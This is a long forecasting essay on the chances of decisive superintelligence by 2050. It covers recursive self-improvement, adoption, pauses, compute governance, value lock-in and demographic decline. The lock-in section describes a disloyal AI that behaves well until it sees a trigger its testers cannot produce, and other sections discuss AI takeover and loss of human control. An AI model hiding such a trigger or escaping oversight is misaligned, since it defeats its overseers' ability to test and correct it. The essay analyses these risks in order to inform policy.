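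Some knowledge also requires slow experiments. Narayanan's example is medicine, where clinical trials often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a modern model trained only on scientific knowledge from before Newton could work out general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. If AI has to form new concepts from raw observations and test them in the physical world, it may progress no faster than ordinary science.

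Dwarkesh Patel answers several of these objections in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He argues that researchers can measure general ability by how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Better learning methods tend to work in many fields. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, then found them useful elsewhere.

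Patel also tried to learn who produces the improvements in training data. With a Princeton student, Jerry Han, he compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, using at least tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They found that better data contributed more than better designs to progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and from synthetic (computer-generated) data. Machine-learning researchers can do this work without being experts in medicine or law, so AI that automates their jobs might do it too. Patel imagines such AI making as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

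This is good evidence against the idea that every improvement needs new data from human experts, though it concerns only pre-training. It is a weaker answer to Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel discusses. She argues that most of the work is in defining a measure of progress that AI can improve on without gaming it. METR found in November that AI's designs for new evaluations were useless, which supports her argument. Genewein and colleagues also consider testing general intelligence above the human level an unsolved problem, and warn that self-improvement could stall without such tests.

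Poor tests are probably the most serious technical obstacle to superintelligence soon after AGI, but they would have to remain one for more than two decades to delay it past 2050. Even slow experiments don't take that long. A 15-year clinical trial programme that started in 2030 would finish in 2045. A superintelligence also wouldn't need to master medicine to become decisive if it was good enough at cyberattacks, weapons design or persuasion.

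Narayanan also argues that many tasks have built-in limits on performance. Chaos makes it practically impossible to predict the exact weather a year ahead, however intelligent the forecaster. He thinks a surprising number of tasks are similar, and that people are already close to the limit on them. If persuasion and military strategy are among these tasks, a superintelligence would gain less power from being cleverer than people, and so would be less likely to be decisive even if it arrived early.

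### Slow adoption by firms and institutions

Most organisations will not give important decisions to AI that fails unpredictably. Narayanan's team at Princeton measured the reliability of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. One agent with 70 percent accuracy might always succeed on the same 70 percent of tasks, so a firm can safely use it for those. Another might have a 30 percent chance of failing at any task, which makes it far less useful for automation. The agent benchmarks that his team examined would give both agents the same score.

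Speeding up one part of a job also does little for the rest. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of software engineering, and the rest was deciding what to build, delivering it and maintaining it. Even if AI did all the coding and debugging instantly, about two-thirds of the work would remain. He expects AI to transform the economy over a couple of decades, as firms connect it to their existing systems, professionals share their unwritten knowledge with it, and governments change regulations. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly separates faster model improvement from wider social effects, and suspects that better models will not remove many of the barriers to adoption. Smith writes on Noahpinion that AGI or superintelligence is certainly here, yet the world remains much the same.

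Slow adoption mainly lowers the chance that superintelligence would be decisive, because gradual disempowerment cannot happen until institutions have handed many of their powers to AI. Slow adoption also reduces the revenue that pays for new chips, which could delay AGI. But a system could become decisive from inside the company that built it, and competition could make armies adopt AI sooner than hospitals or law firms do.

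On Narayanan's schedule of a couple of decades from 2026, AI could be used throughout the economy before 2050. His stronger reason for expecting people to remain in charge is that he thinks governments can, with considerable effort, prevent AI from owning and running companies. He thinks such a world would already be catastrophic for dignity and democracy, even if the AI behaved well. He compares future workers to crane operators, who control machines that do the heavy lifting. Someone who accepts his schedule for adoption but doubts that governments will succeed could still expect decisive superintelligence by 2050.

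### Far apart on 2029, closer on 2050

Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project debated the next few years in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, which he states as 10 to 20 percent over three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent.

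Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI can keep speeding up its own development with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data, often called the "software-only singularity". AI would have to become many orders of magnitude more efficient before this feedback loop ran out, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely. Kokotajlo thinks progress will probably accelerate a lot once AI automates AI research, and that this will soon remove present weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data.

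Even so, Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he does not expect AI to stay limited until 2050. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, he had expected AI to take about thirty years to automate all remote work. His date has therefore moved about fifteen years closer in nineteen months, although the two questions may have differed. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, he also said that some of his 2023 predictions, including those about mathematics, had been too conservative.

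Erdil and Kokotajlo may disagree less about 2050 than about 2028. Suppose Erdil gives full automation a 20 percent chance by the end of 2028 and a 50 percent chance by the end of 2040. This implies that, in each year between those dates, full automation has about a 3.8 percent chance of arriving if it hasn't already. If that rate continues, the chance by 2050 is 66 percent. Suppose Kokotajlo gives 55 percent by the end of 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. His probability is then almost three times Erdil's for 2028, but less than one and a half times Erdil's for 2050.

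If superintelligence follows full automation quickly and has a 40 percent chance of being decisive, the forecasts for decisive superintelligence are 26 percent using Erdil's dates and 36 percent using Kokotajlo's. If the chance of being decisive is 80 percent, the forecasts are 53 and 72 percent. Doubling that chance therefore changes either forecast more than switching between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's dates does.

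In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was a century or perhaps several centuries away (Bergal 2019). He also thought it too early to put much effort into AI risk (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*). He said this before GPT-3, and few sceptics who have followed recent progress now give dates that late. Someone who accepts dates like Erdil's needs another reason for a low forecast, such as a low chance of decisiveness, a long halt, or a definition that requires AI to take over every physical job. Given the 66 percent above, a forecast of 15 percent implies that a superintelligence would have less than a one-in-four chance of being decisive.

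Many of the early dates also assume that nobody slows development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50 percent likely. He would be surprised, however, not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody acts to slow progress. The November forecasts by the AI Futures Project and Paul Christiano make the same assumption. The table shows what the forecasts in this section assume about slowing development.

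| Forecast | Figure | Assumption about deliberate slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil, intelligence explosion and full automation | 20% before 2029; median of 2040 | None given with the figures |
| Kokotajlo, intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 | No substantial slowdown in his prediction that people will lose control |
| Patel, superintelligence | By 2030 | None given with the date |
| Mowshowitz, something close to a superhuman AI researcher | Probably by the end of 2028 | No slowdown |
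| Forethought, software loop sustains acceleration | About 50%, once AI automates AI research | No human action to slow progress |
| Whitfill and colleagues, one-month tasks at 50% reliability | 2033 | Slower growth in computing power, but no pause |
| Narayanan, economic transformation | A couple of decades | Regulation slows adoption, but no halt to development |
| Hanson, human-level AI | A century or more from 2019 | None given with the figure |

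### Pacing and pauses

Governments or companies could also slow AI on purpose. Depending on when they acted, this would delay AGI or the step from AGI to superintelligence. It might also make superintelligence less likely to be decisive by giving people time to find better ways to control AI.

Proposals made in 2026 differ greatly in how long they would delay superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Even ten 90-day waits would add only about two and a half years. Amodei opposes a general pause but wants governments to have the power to block risky training, which could cause longer delays. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano wants a pause until security and alignment (making AI pursue the goals its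 developers intend) are much better. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, a proposal that includes a pause from 2035 to 2040.

A pause in research may delay superintelligence by less than its own length if companies keep buying chips. In the paper's model, the total stock of computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After a five-year pause, companies would have about 1,000 times as much computing power and could do research 32 times as fast. Suppose the pause began in 2035, when the remaining work would take two years at that year's speed. Without a pause, growing computing power would shorten that to about 15 months. With the pause, the work would take about three weeks once it resumed. The five-year pause would delay the result by about 3.8 years, even without counting the speed-up from better AI. The extra chips would also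 help anyone who secretly broke the pause agreement catch up sooner.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes how to avoid this rebound by limiting the share of computing power that companies use for research when they resume. In its scenario, computing power quadruples each year and half of it normally goes to making AI more capable. A company that started a year late could follow its original pace by using an eighth of its computing power for this instead of half. Inspectors would have to check how companies used their chips as well as how many they owned.

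Better algorithms would make a pause harder to maintain over the 24 years it has to last. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" that would prevent training runs above a certain amount of computation. But the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). If that continued for 24 years, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 280 billion, and no fixed limit would work. A halt would slow this trend by reducing experiments, but a lasting one would probably also have to restrict research on algorithms, which is harder to monitor than large data centres. Sudden advances in algorithms could also make the agreement unsafe with little warning.

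Political commitment would also have to last. An agreement with a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year has a 29 percent chance of lasting 24 years. If the annual chance of collapse is 1 percent, the chance of lasting that long rises to 79 percent. Genewein and colleagues doubt that governments will coordinate worldwide, because states that refuse a useful technology tend to lose economic and military power to those that adopt it. They also think a large, visible accident could turn the public against AI so strongly that further development became politically impossible.

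Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, while Kokotajlo expects people to lose control unless companies slow down substantially. Both think the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence is likely to require a global treaty. Scott Alexander gives a well-designed pause by the two countries about a 40 percent chance, which is more hopeful than Genewein and colleagues' view.

A forecaster who has assumed no slowdown can multiply the forecast by the chance that no halt will start before superintelligence arrives and last beyond 2050. If such a halt has a 20 percent chance of happening, a forecast of 33 percent falls to 26 percent. Shorter pauses matter much less if superintelligence would otherwise arrive around 2030 than if it would arrive in the late 2040s.

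### War, economic collapse and other catastrophes

War could destroy chip factories and cut off the chip trade, and a depression could end the investment that pays for chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates for war, pandemics and severe depressions together imply a 40 percent chance that at least one of them derails AGI by 2043, though they probably gave too much weight to Taiwan when estimating the risk from war. War could also speed up AI, because governments at war might spend far more on it and worry less about safety.

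Most such events would delay AI without stopping it for good. Suppose a forecaster gives decisive superintelligence a 15 percent chance by 2035 and a further 18 percent chance spread evenly over 2036 to 2050, for a total of 33 percent. A war in 2030 that set AI back ten years would push any arrival due between 2041 and 2050 past 2050, which would lower the total to 21 percent. If such a war has a 30 percent chance, the overall forecast falls only to about 29 percent. A collapse of industrial civilisation would prevent nearly all later arrivals, but a 3 percent chance of one would lower the forecast by at most one more point.

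## How would decisive superintelligence change the centuries after it?

The effects of most events fade or mix with those of later ones. A decisive superintelligence could be an exception because it might speed up change, let somebody make the result permanent, and spread that result over far more minds and places than exist today.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that once AI can do nearly all the thinking in research, it will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate the speed, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. People would walk on the Moon less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer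 the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed they would have chosen a much riskier course with only 24 hours to decide.

The argument starts from growth in research effort. The number of human researchers worldwide grows by about 4 percent a year. In early 2025, the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling tenfold a year and the computing power available to run models was growing 2.5-fold a year. If those trends continued, the number of AI researchers of fixed ability could grow 25-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this 600 times faster than human growth, because they compare an annual increase of 2,400 percent with one of 4 percent. Measured by doubling time, it is only about 80 times faster, since the AI workforce would double every 2.6 months and the human one every 18 years.

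To convert research effort into technology, they use the same equation that Cunningham and colleagues applied to AI research, with numbers for the whole economy. If research effort grows at a steady rate g, technology eventually grows at λg/β, where λ is 0.75 and β is 2.4. Research effort usually grows 4 percent a year, which gives technological growth of 1.25 percent. For technology to grow ten times as fast, research effort has to jump immediately by a factor of about 21.5 (10^(1/0.75)), then grow 40 percent a year to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Over ten years, the total increase is roughly 620-fold (21.5 × 1.4¹⁰). In their conservative scenario, AI research effort increases ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort, even though the largest training runs stop growing and no software feedback loop occurs. Under the equation, that increase produces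 more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate.

Research also needs laboratories, materials and time. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by requiring a 10,000-fold increase in effort, and the increase in their conservative scenario is still a thousand times larger. But in a footnote crediting the economist Philip Trammell, they consider the possibility that extra researchers soon run out of tasks they can do in parallel. Ten million times the effort would then make technology advance only about 13 times as fast, and less than that once ideas become harder to find. They concede that the case would then no longer be clear. A "century" of progress is also an average across fields, so mathematics and software could advance much faster while drug development barely sped up.

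AI researchers expect a slower start. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the full report on AI Impacts' 2023 survey, gives their median estimates of the chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster after machines outperform people at every task: 20 percent after two years and 80 percent after thirty. The medians were the same in 2016. If such machines arrived in 2040, many of these researchers would not be surprised to see the acceleration begin after 2050.

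### From ideas to factories

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the new technology to include robots that can replace nearly all manual workers. Factories run by such robots could build more robots and more factories, a process they call an industrial explosion. In one of their examples, a factory takes two years to build another, and three-quarters of all factories are building more factories, so the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years. If world energy use grew at that rate, it would rise a billionfold in about 75 years. At 3 percent a year, the same growth would take 700 years. Solar farms in space could supply that much energy by capturing a thousandth of the Sun's output.

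They also estimate how quickly robots might pay for themselves. A $100,000 robot that works almost around the clock could replace $250,000 worth of labour a year, so even with $25,000 in running costs it would pay for itself in under six months. Such returns would shrink as robots became common and lowered the price of the work they do. Robots this capable also have to be developed first, and MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the general-purpose robots of 2025 to an extremely drunk person. The industrial explosion is therefore more speculative than the acceleration in research, and would probably come later.

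Economic statistics might understate the changes superintelligence brings. Farming employed much of the American workforce in 1900 and now produces less than 1 percent of national output, because people did not want much more food as it became cheaper to produce. Robots could likewise multiply the quantity of goods while measured growth stayed modest, so the expert panel's forecast of 5 percent growth in 2050 does not rule out a great physical expansion.

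People would not speed up along with the machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Elections, treaties and court cases would take about as long as they do now, so whoever already held power when the acceleration began would make many of the decisions, some of which could be hard to undo.

### Could anyone make the result last?

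An outcome that is hard to reverse might last for a century or for a billion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their argument requires only roughly human-level AI, and they don't estimate how likely anyone is to build such institutions.

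The paper begins with why past regimes ended. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Leaders die, and their successors want different things. New technology favours new values, as the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. Soldiers and officials join coups or let them happen. A world government would have no foreign enemies, digital officials would not age, and loyal AI soldiers would not rebel. Ageing may matter less than expected, though. The paper cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without it.

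A lasting institution has to store its goal, keep acting on it and survive. Storage is the easiest part. Suppose an institution keeps five copies of a file and each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. If it goes with the majority, it makes a mistake only when at least three copies are wrong, which has a chance of about one in 100 million. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them on different continents. It could also store whole AI minds that understood the goal, and ask them how to apply it to situations its founders never imagined.

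An AI that acts in the world has to learn, and learning might change its goals even if they were copied exactly at the start. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that for every important decision, the institution could restart the original AI, explain the situation to several copies in different ways and let them debate it. Other copies would supervise the systems that had been working for longer. If the institution still feared a change of values, it could ban philosophy or halt technological progress.

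These safeguards have gaps. A disloyal AI could behave well until it saw a signal that its testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Examining the AI's internal workings might reveal the plan, but nobody can yet do this reliably for an advanced model. Halting progress would require the institution to stop everyone else from building better AI, and it would make leaving Earth harder before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable in one or two billion years. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about this part than about storage and defence, though they think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all drift from within.

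They deal with rivals by assuming an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power. It could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with about the computing power of a human brain cost $10 an hour, or nearly $90,000 a year. If the price fell tenfold each decade, it would be under $1,000 a year by 2042. Constant surveillance might not be necessary, since the institution would mainly need to stop people from building powerful weapons or leaving for space. Their main doubt is about hacking, because a centralised world might have weaknesses that a divided one does not.

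This argument depends heavily on the assumption of total dominance. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) tries to relax that assumption. It argues that a single country could make its own constitution permanent, and that two rivals could permanently bind their armies to a treaty if each could verify what the other's military AI would do. But a country that locks in its rules at home can still lose a war, and the treaty would require solving the same problem of reading an AI's goals.

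Natural disasters are a much smaller threat. Ord has estimated the natural risk of extinction or permanent collapse at about one in 10,000 per century. If that risk never changed, a civilisation would have a 37 percent chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years. An AI civilisation should do better, because it could not catch human diseases and could use nuclear power while volcanic dust blocked the Sun. Political shocks could be more frequent than they are now. Robin Hanson has imagined digital minds that experience about a thousand years in each calendar year, and there is good reason to doubt that a government of such minds would stay the same for a century.

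Those in charge could also change their minds. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with digital copies of himself. Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of a human mind might fight each other, since each would want its own happiness. They also accept that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution they could never alter. Rulers could, however, make their regime a little more stable every decade without deciding to make it permanent. They might also edit their own minds so that they never wanted to change course.

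Forecasts for the next few centuries do not need anything like million-year stability. This table shows how long an arrangement set up at the end of 2050 would last if it had the same chance of breaking down every year:

| Yearly chance of breakdown | Still in place in 2200 | In 3000 | After a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | Under 0.01% | Almost none |
| 0.1% | 86% | 39% | Almost none |
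| 0.01% | 99% | 91% | Almost none |
| 1 in 10 million | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 90% |

An institution ten times as durable as a government with a 1 percent yearly risk of falling would probably still be in power in 2200. Lasting millions of years would require far greater reliability, and no human institution offers a useful precedent. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) he named lock-in as a weak point of his case and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues have since supplied much of the missing detail, but no one has tested their safeguards on an AI that keeps learning for decades.

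### More minds and more places

Software can multiply much faster than people. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with 100,000 human-level AI researchers. If their number grew 25-fold a year, it would pass today's human population of 8 billion in about three and a half years. At the conservative rate of fivefold growth a year, it would take about seven years.

Nobody knows whether such systems would be conscious. Their own statements would be poor evidence, because the companies selling them have a reason to make AI companions seem to have feelings and to train AI workers to deny having any. If digital minds do matter morally, most of the welfare and suffering in later centuries could be theirs, and early laws would affect a very large number of them. A law giving every copy a vote, for example, would give power to whichever AI copied itself fastest.

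A country could use space to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so the first country to build industry in space could become much richer than any other without attacking anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to the Russian state, which used a technological advantage to expand its territory about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and still draws power from that land. International agreements made in advance could prevent a race to industrialize space.

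Settling other stars looks physically possible. The minimum energy needed to send 10 billion one-kilogram probes at 99 percent of the speed of light is less than the Sun gives off in a minute. The probes would need to carry only information and machinery to start a new civilisation, not people. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that settled star systems would be easy to defend, partly because a cloud of dust could destroy anything arriving that fast, but they know of no thorough study of the question.

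Distance limits how much of this could happen within a thousand years. A probe launched in 2051 could travel no more than about 950 light-years by 3000, roughly a hundredth of the width of the Milky Way. Getting to any of the billions of reachable galaxies beyond it would take much longer. Space therefore matters to a forecast for 3000 mainly because of industry around the Sun and perhaps the first settlements around nearby stars.

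### Who might be in charge

The arrival of a decisive superintelligence would not by itself determine which kind of future follows.

| Outcome | Who directs the future | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Probably AI | None survive |
| Rule by AI | AI that people cannot overrule | They may live well or badly, but cannot change who rules |
| Rule by a small group | A dictator, company or coalition with obedient AI | Their lives depend on what the rulers want |
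| Shared control | Many people or countries | They keep a say, perhaps under rules that nobody can amend |
| Broad flourishing | People, AI or both | Most live long, free and prosperous lives |

These outcomes overlap. Flourishing describes how well lives go, so it could occur under shared control or a benevolent AI. If AI caused human extinction, the planet would probably not be left empty, since MacAskill expects such an AI to go on building a civilisation of its own. If something else killed every human but spared most other mammals, he thinks another species would more likely than not develop civilisation eventually, but this could take hundreds of millions of years.

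Making AI obedient would lower the chance of rule by AI but could raise the chance of rule by a small group. A dictator today needs soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse an order. If AI did all their jobs and obeyed only the dictator, a revolt would have little chance of success. MacAskill thinks rulers could eventually design new minds that sincerely support them, in which case the regime might not need to spy on its citizens.

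Shared control does not guarantee flourishing either. Several countries could agree on permanent rules they later regret, or make the same moral mistake. According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, MacAskill thinks the best possible future is a very narrow target that humanity could easily miss. Someone who considers many futures about equally good would worry less about missing it and more about keeping people in control.

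### Bringing events forward or changing their course

Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, offers a way to compare these effects. He draws the value of humanity's existence at each moment, v(t), as a curve over time. If humanity lasts until time τ, the total value of its future is the area under the curve:

V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt = v̄ × τ

Here v̄ is the average value per year. Ord leaves open what makes life valuable, but he assumes that value at different times can be added up and that a good year in the distant future counts as much as one now.

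An event that only brings progress forward shifts the whole curve of value over time to the left. Humanity skips a period at today's level and gains one of the same length at its final level. For a small shift of δt years, the gain is approximately (v_τ − v₀) × δt, where v₀ is the value of a year now and v_τ is the value of a year at the end. This formula does not include the length of the future. A change that makes every later year better by some percentage adds that percentage of the whole area under the curve, so its value increases with the length of the future.

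Suppose a year now is worth 1, and the value of a year soon rises to 10 and stays there for a million years. The total value is then about 10 million. If a century of progress takes ten years instead, humanity reaches each later stage about 90 years sooner.

| Change | Effect on the total |
|---|---|
| Everything happens 90 years sooner, and humanity ends on the same date | A gain of at most 810 |
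| Everything happens 90 years sooner, including humanity's end | A loss of at least 90 |
| Every year is 1% better | A gain of 100,000 |
| The chance of surviving this century rises by one percentage point | A gain of 100,000 |
| Bad rulers halve the value of every year | A loss of 5 million |

How soon superintelligence arrives matters little to the centuries after it unless the timing also affects who rules or whether anyone survives. Its arrival in 2045 instead of 2060 would make an enormous difference, for example, if people could have used those fifteen years to avoid rule by AI.

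The ranking depends on how long the future lasts. If humanity had only a thousand years left, a 1 percent improvement would be worth about 100 units, while bringing progress forward by 90 years could be worth several hundred. Someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries therefore has good reason to value faster progress for its own sake. Ord's method also measures only value, so it leaves out any rule against taking power from people even when this would make them better off.

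Ord also asks whether the same change would have happened later anyway, a test that many apparent turning points fail. People invented agriculture independently in at least five parts of the world, so its first inventors probably only made it happen sooner. Superintelligence may be similar, since several companies and countries are trying to build it. Who controls it first is more likely to make a lasting difference, but only if their successors could not undo what they did.

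### Can any event have effects that predictable?

A common objection is that the effects of anything people do now will fade over thousands of years. Empires, religions and economic systems have changed constantly, and few events of the distant past had effects that anyone could have predicted. MacAskill replies that past change does not guarantee future change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably but always comes to rest. The comparison shows only that a system can settle down. His better argument is that death, rebellion and new inventions have caused much of the change so far. Advanced technology could put an end to death and rebellion, and there could eventually be nothing left to invent.

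Critics can accept this and still think that today's events will make little difference. Finnveden and colleagues describe two ways the future could turn out the same regardless of who starts in charge. Competition might favour whichever beings reproduce most successfully, or intelligent beings might all reach the same moral conclusions after enough thought. Both are possible, but a ruler with no competitors has little reason to fear being outgrown, and moral inquiry will not persuade a ruler who bans it.

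Hanson, who is sceptical of many of these arguments, replies in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that even a power dominating Earth's civilisation would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. This is a good reason to doubt that anything will last trillions of years, but it doesn't affect a forecast for the year 3000.

Effects can also last without being predictable. A permanent world government might be good or bad, and a forecaster in 2026 may have no idea which. MacAskill accepts that persistence is not enough and that people also need some idea whether the effect will make the future better or worse. He points out that nearly everyone who wants to prevent an AI takeover already makes such a judgement, because AI would probably build a civilisation afterwards. If people can judge that civilisation to be worse than a human one, he sees no strong reason they could not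 also compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China.

That comparison is harder than he suggests. A forecaster can be fairly confident that people who keep some power will look after human interests better than an AI with unrelated goals, but much less confident about what either country would want after centuries of rapid change. MacAskill himself expects this century to remove only about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future, leaving about two-thirds in 2100. He expects that reduction to come mostly from events other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

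## What does the long-range future look like if it has not arrived by 2050?

A one-in-three chance of decisive superintelligence by 2050 leaves a two-in-three chance that it arrives later or never. The one-in-three chance implies a constant rate of about 1.7 percent a year. If that rate continued, a world without decisive superintelligence at the end of 2050 would have a 57 percent chance of getting it by 2100 and a 92 percent chance by 2200.

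A constant rate assumes that forecasters would learn nothing from 24 years without success. Suppose instead that a forecaster considers two cases equally likely. In one, superintelligence is fairly easy to build, and a decisive one has a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2050. In the other, it is very hard to build, and the chance is 7 percent. The average is also about one in three. If none arrived by 2050, the probability of the hard case should rise from 50 to 70 percent. With the same yearly rate in each case as before, the chance of arrival would then be only 35 percent by 2100 and 55 percent by 2200.

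Robin Hanson gave another reason to doubt a constant rate in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts. If human-level AI came from a single great discovery that people expected to take two centuries, it would have about a 1-in-200 chance of arriving in any given year. If it came from thousands of small improvements, it would be very unlikely to arrive early and would most likely arrive near the expected date. Hanson thinks small improvements are normal, and cites the fairly smooth progress of the best locomotives since about 1800. On this view, a forecaster in 2050 should look at how far AI has come. If it is already close to human level, its chance of arriving in the following decades could be well above what a constant rate implies.

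### Reasons for the delay

If the delay was caused by a technical barrier that nobody knew how to get past, the yearly chance of arrival might be 0.5 percent, which gives 22 percent by 2100. The yearly figure is a guess about how likely someone is to discover a way past the barrier, and it could change overnight if someone did.

If governments had enforced a ban, the chance of superintelligence arriving after 2050 would depend mainly on politics. Chips built for other uses during the ban could let superintelligence follow within a few years of the ban's collapse. A ban with a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year has a 39 percent chance of ending by 2100. At 5 percent a year, the chance is 92 percent.

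A catastrophe would delay superintelligence for as long as recovery took. If a war destroyed the chip industry and rebuilding lasted until 2080, and the annual chance of superintelligence then returned to 1.7 percent, the chance of it arriving by 2100 would be 29 percent. A collapse of industrial civilisation could delay it for centuries or prevent it permanently.

Superintelligence might also exist in 2050 without being decisive, because human institutions still controlled it. The question would then be how long they could keep control. A 1 percent chance each year of losing it permanently adds up to a 39 percent chance by 2100. That world would probably change very fast in the meantime. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, the economist Robin Hanson expects the world economy to double every few months, instead of every fifteen years, once human-level AI is as cheap to rent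 as human workers. Growth is slower now because people take decades to multiply, even though a typical factory produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build.

Advanced AI may therefore exist in 2050 even if decisive superintelligence does not. In the invented example of the three-step chain, AGI exists by 2050 in 46 of the 66 cases without decisive superintelligence. In Metaculus' *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence* (2024), 99 forecasters gave a 5 percent chance of reaching 2050 with neither AGI nor a major global conflict. Their forecast doesn't show how much of the other 95 percent comes from AGI and how much from conflict.

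### A smaller humanity

Slow changes have more time to shape the future if AI does not transform the world first. The one demographers can measure best is the fall in births. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, apparently still the latest full edition, gives an 80 percent chance that world population will peak this century, up from about 30 percent ten years earlier. Its central projection rises from 8.2 billion people in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls slightly to 10.2 billion in 2100.

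World population could peak much sooner. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, estimate that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, the number of births per woman that keeps a population constant in the long run (about 2.1 where few people die young). Their model has population peaking at about 9 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report (红星新闻, *新研究*, 2026). Population can keep growing for decades after fertility falls below replacement because the large generations born earlier are still having children.

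Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick examined 236 countries and territories and found that fertility had its own downward trend in 219 of them, with none levelling off. The fall has been concentrated in poor and middle-income countries. They conjecture that modern life is responsible, because large organisations and formal qualifications make it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) suggests that birth control may also be part of the explanation, since many women took a long time to gain real access to it. Small changes in behaviour have large effects: if half the women in a generation each have one child fewer, average fertility falls from 1.8 to 1.3.

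Projections beyond 2100 depend heavily on where fertility settles. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes new projections to 2300 by the demographer Samir KC. In the central scenario, fertility settles at 1.75 children per woman, and population falls by 58 percent between 2100 and 2300, or about 0.4 percent a year, to about 4.2 billion. The highest of the four scenarios is 1.6 times the lowest in 2100 and 16 times the lowest in 2300, when they range from about 1 billion people to more than 15 billion. Present trends most naturally suggest a long decline, but nobody can forecast the population of 2300 with any confidence.

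### Jones's model of an emptying planet

Fewer people would also have fewer ideas. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out what this does to living standards, using three equations:

Y = A^σ × N

(dA/dt)/A = α × N^λ × A^(−β)

N = N₀ × e^(−ηt)

In the first equation, Y is total output, N is the number of people and A is the stock of ideas. Twice as many people produce twice as much, so income per person depends only on A. One person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others, so ideas can make everyone richer at once.

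The second equation gives the growth rate of knowledge. It is the innovation equation that Cunningham and colleagues applied to AI research, with people in place of research effort. As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the third equation, population shrinks at a constant rate η.

With σ set to 1, income per person approaches a ceiling:

highest income / starting income = (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

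Here g is the initial growth rate of income, which Jones sets at 1 percent a year. Case studies of research productivity suggest a β of about 3 if λ is 1, or about 2 if λ is 0.75. The table uses both pairs.

| Population decline per year | Highest income, as a multiple of starting income | Years to make half of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 to 1.9 | 49 to 73 |
| 0.5% | 1.9 to 2.5 | 86 to 133 |
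| 0.25% | 2.4 to 3.4 | 148 to 241 |

(The paper gives half-lives of 85 to 133 years beside its example of a 1 percent decline, but by its own formula they belong to a decline of 0.5 percent.)

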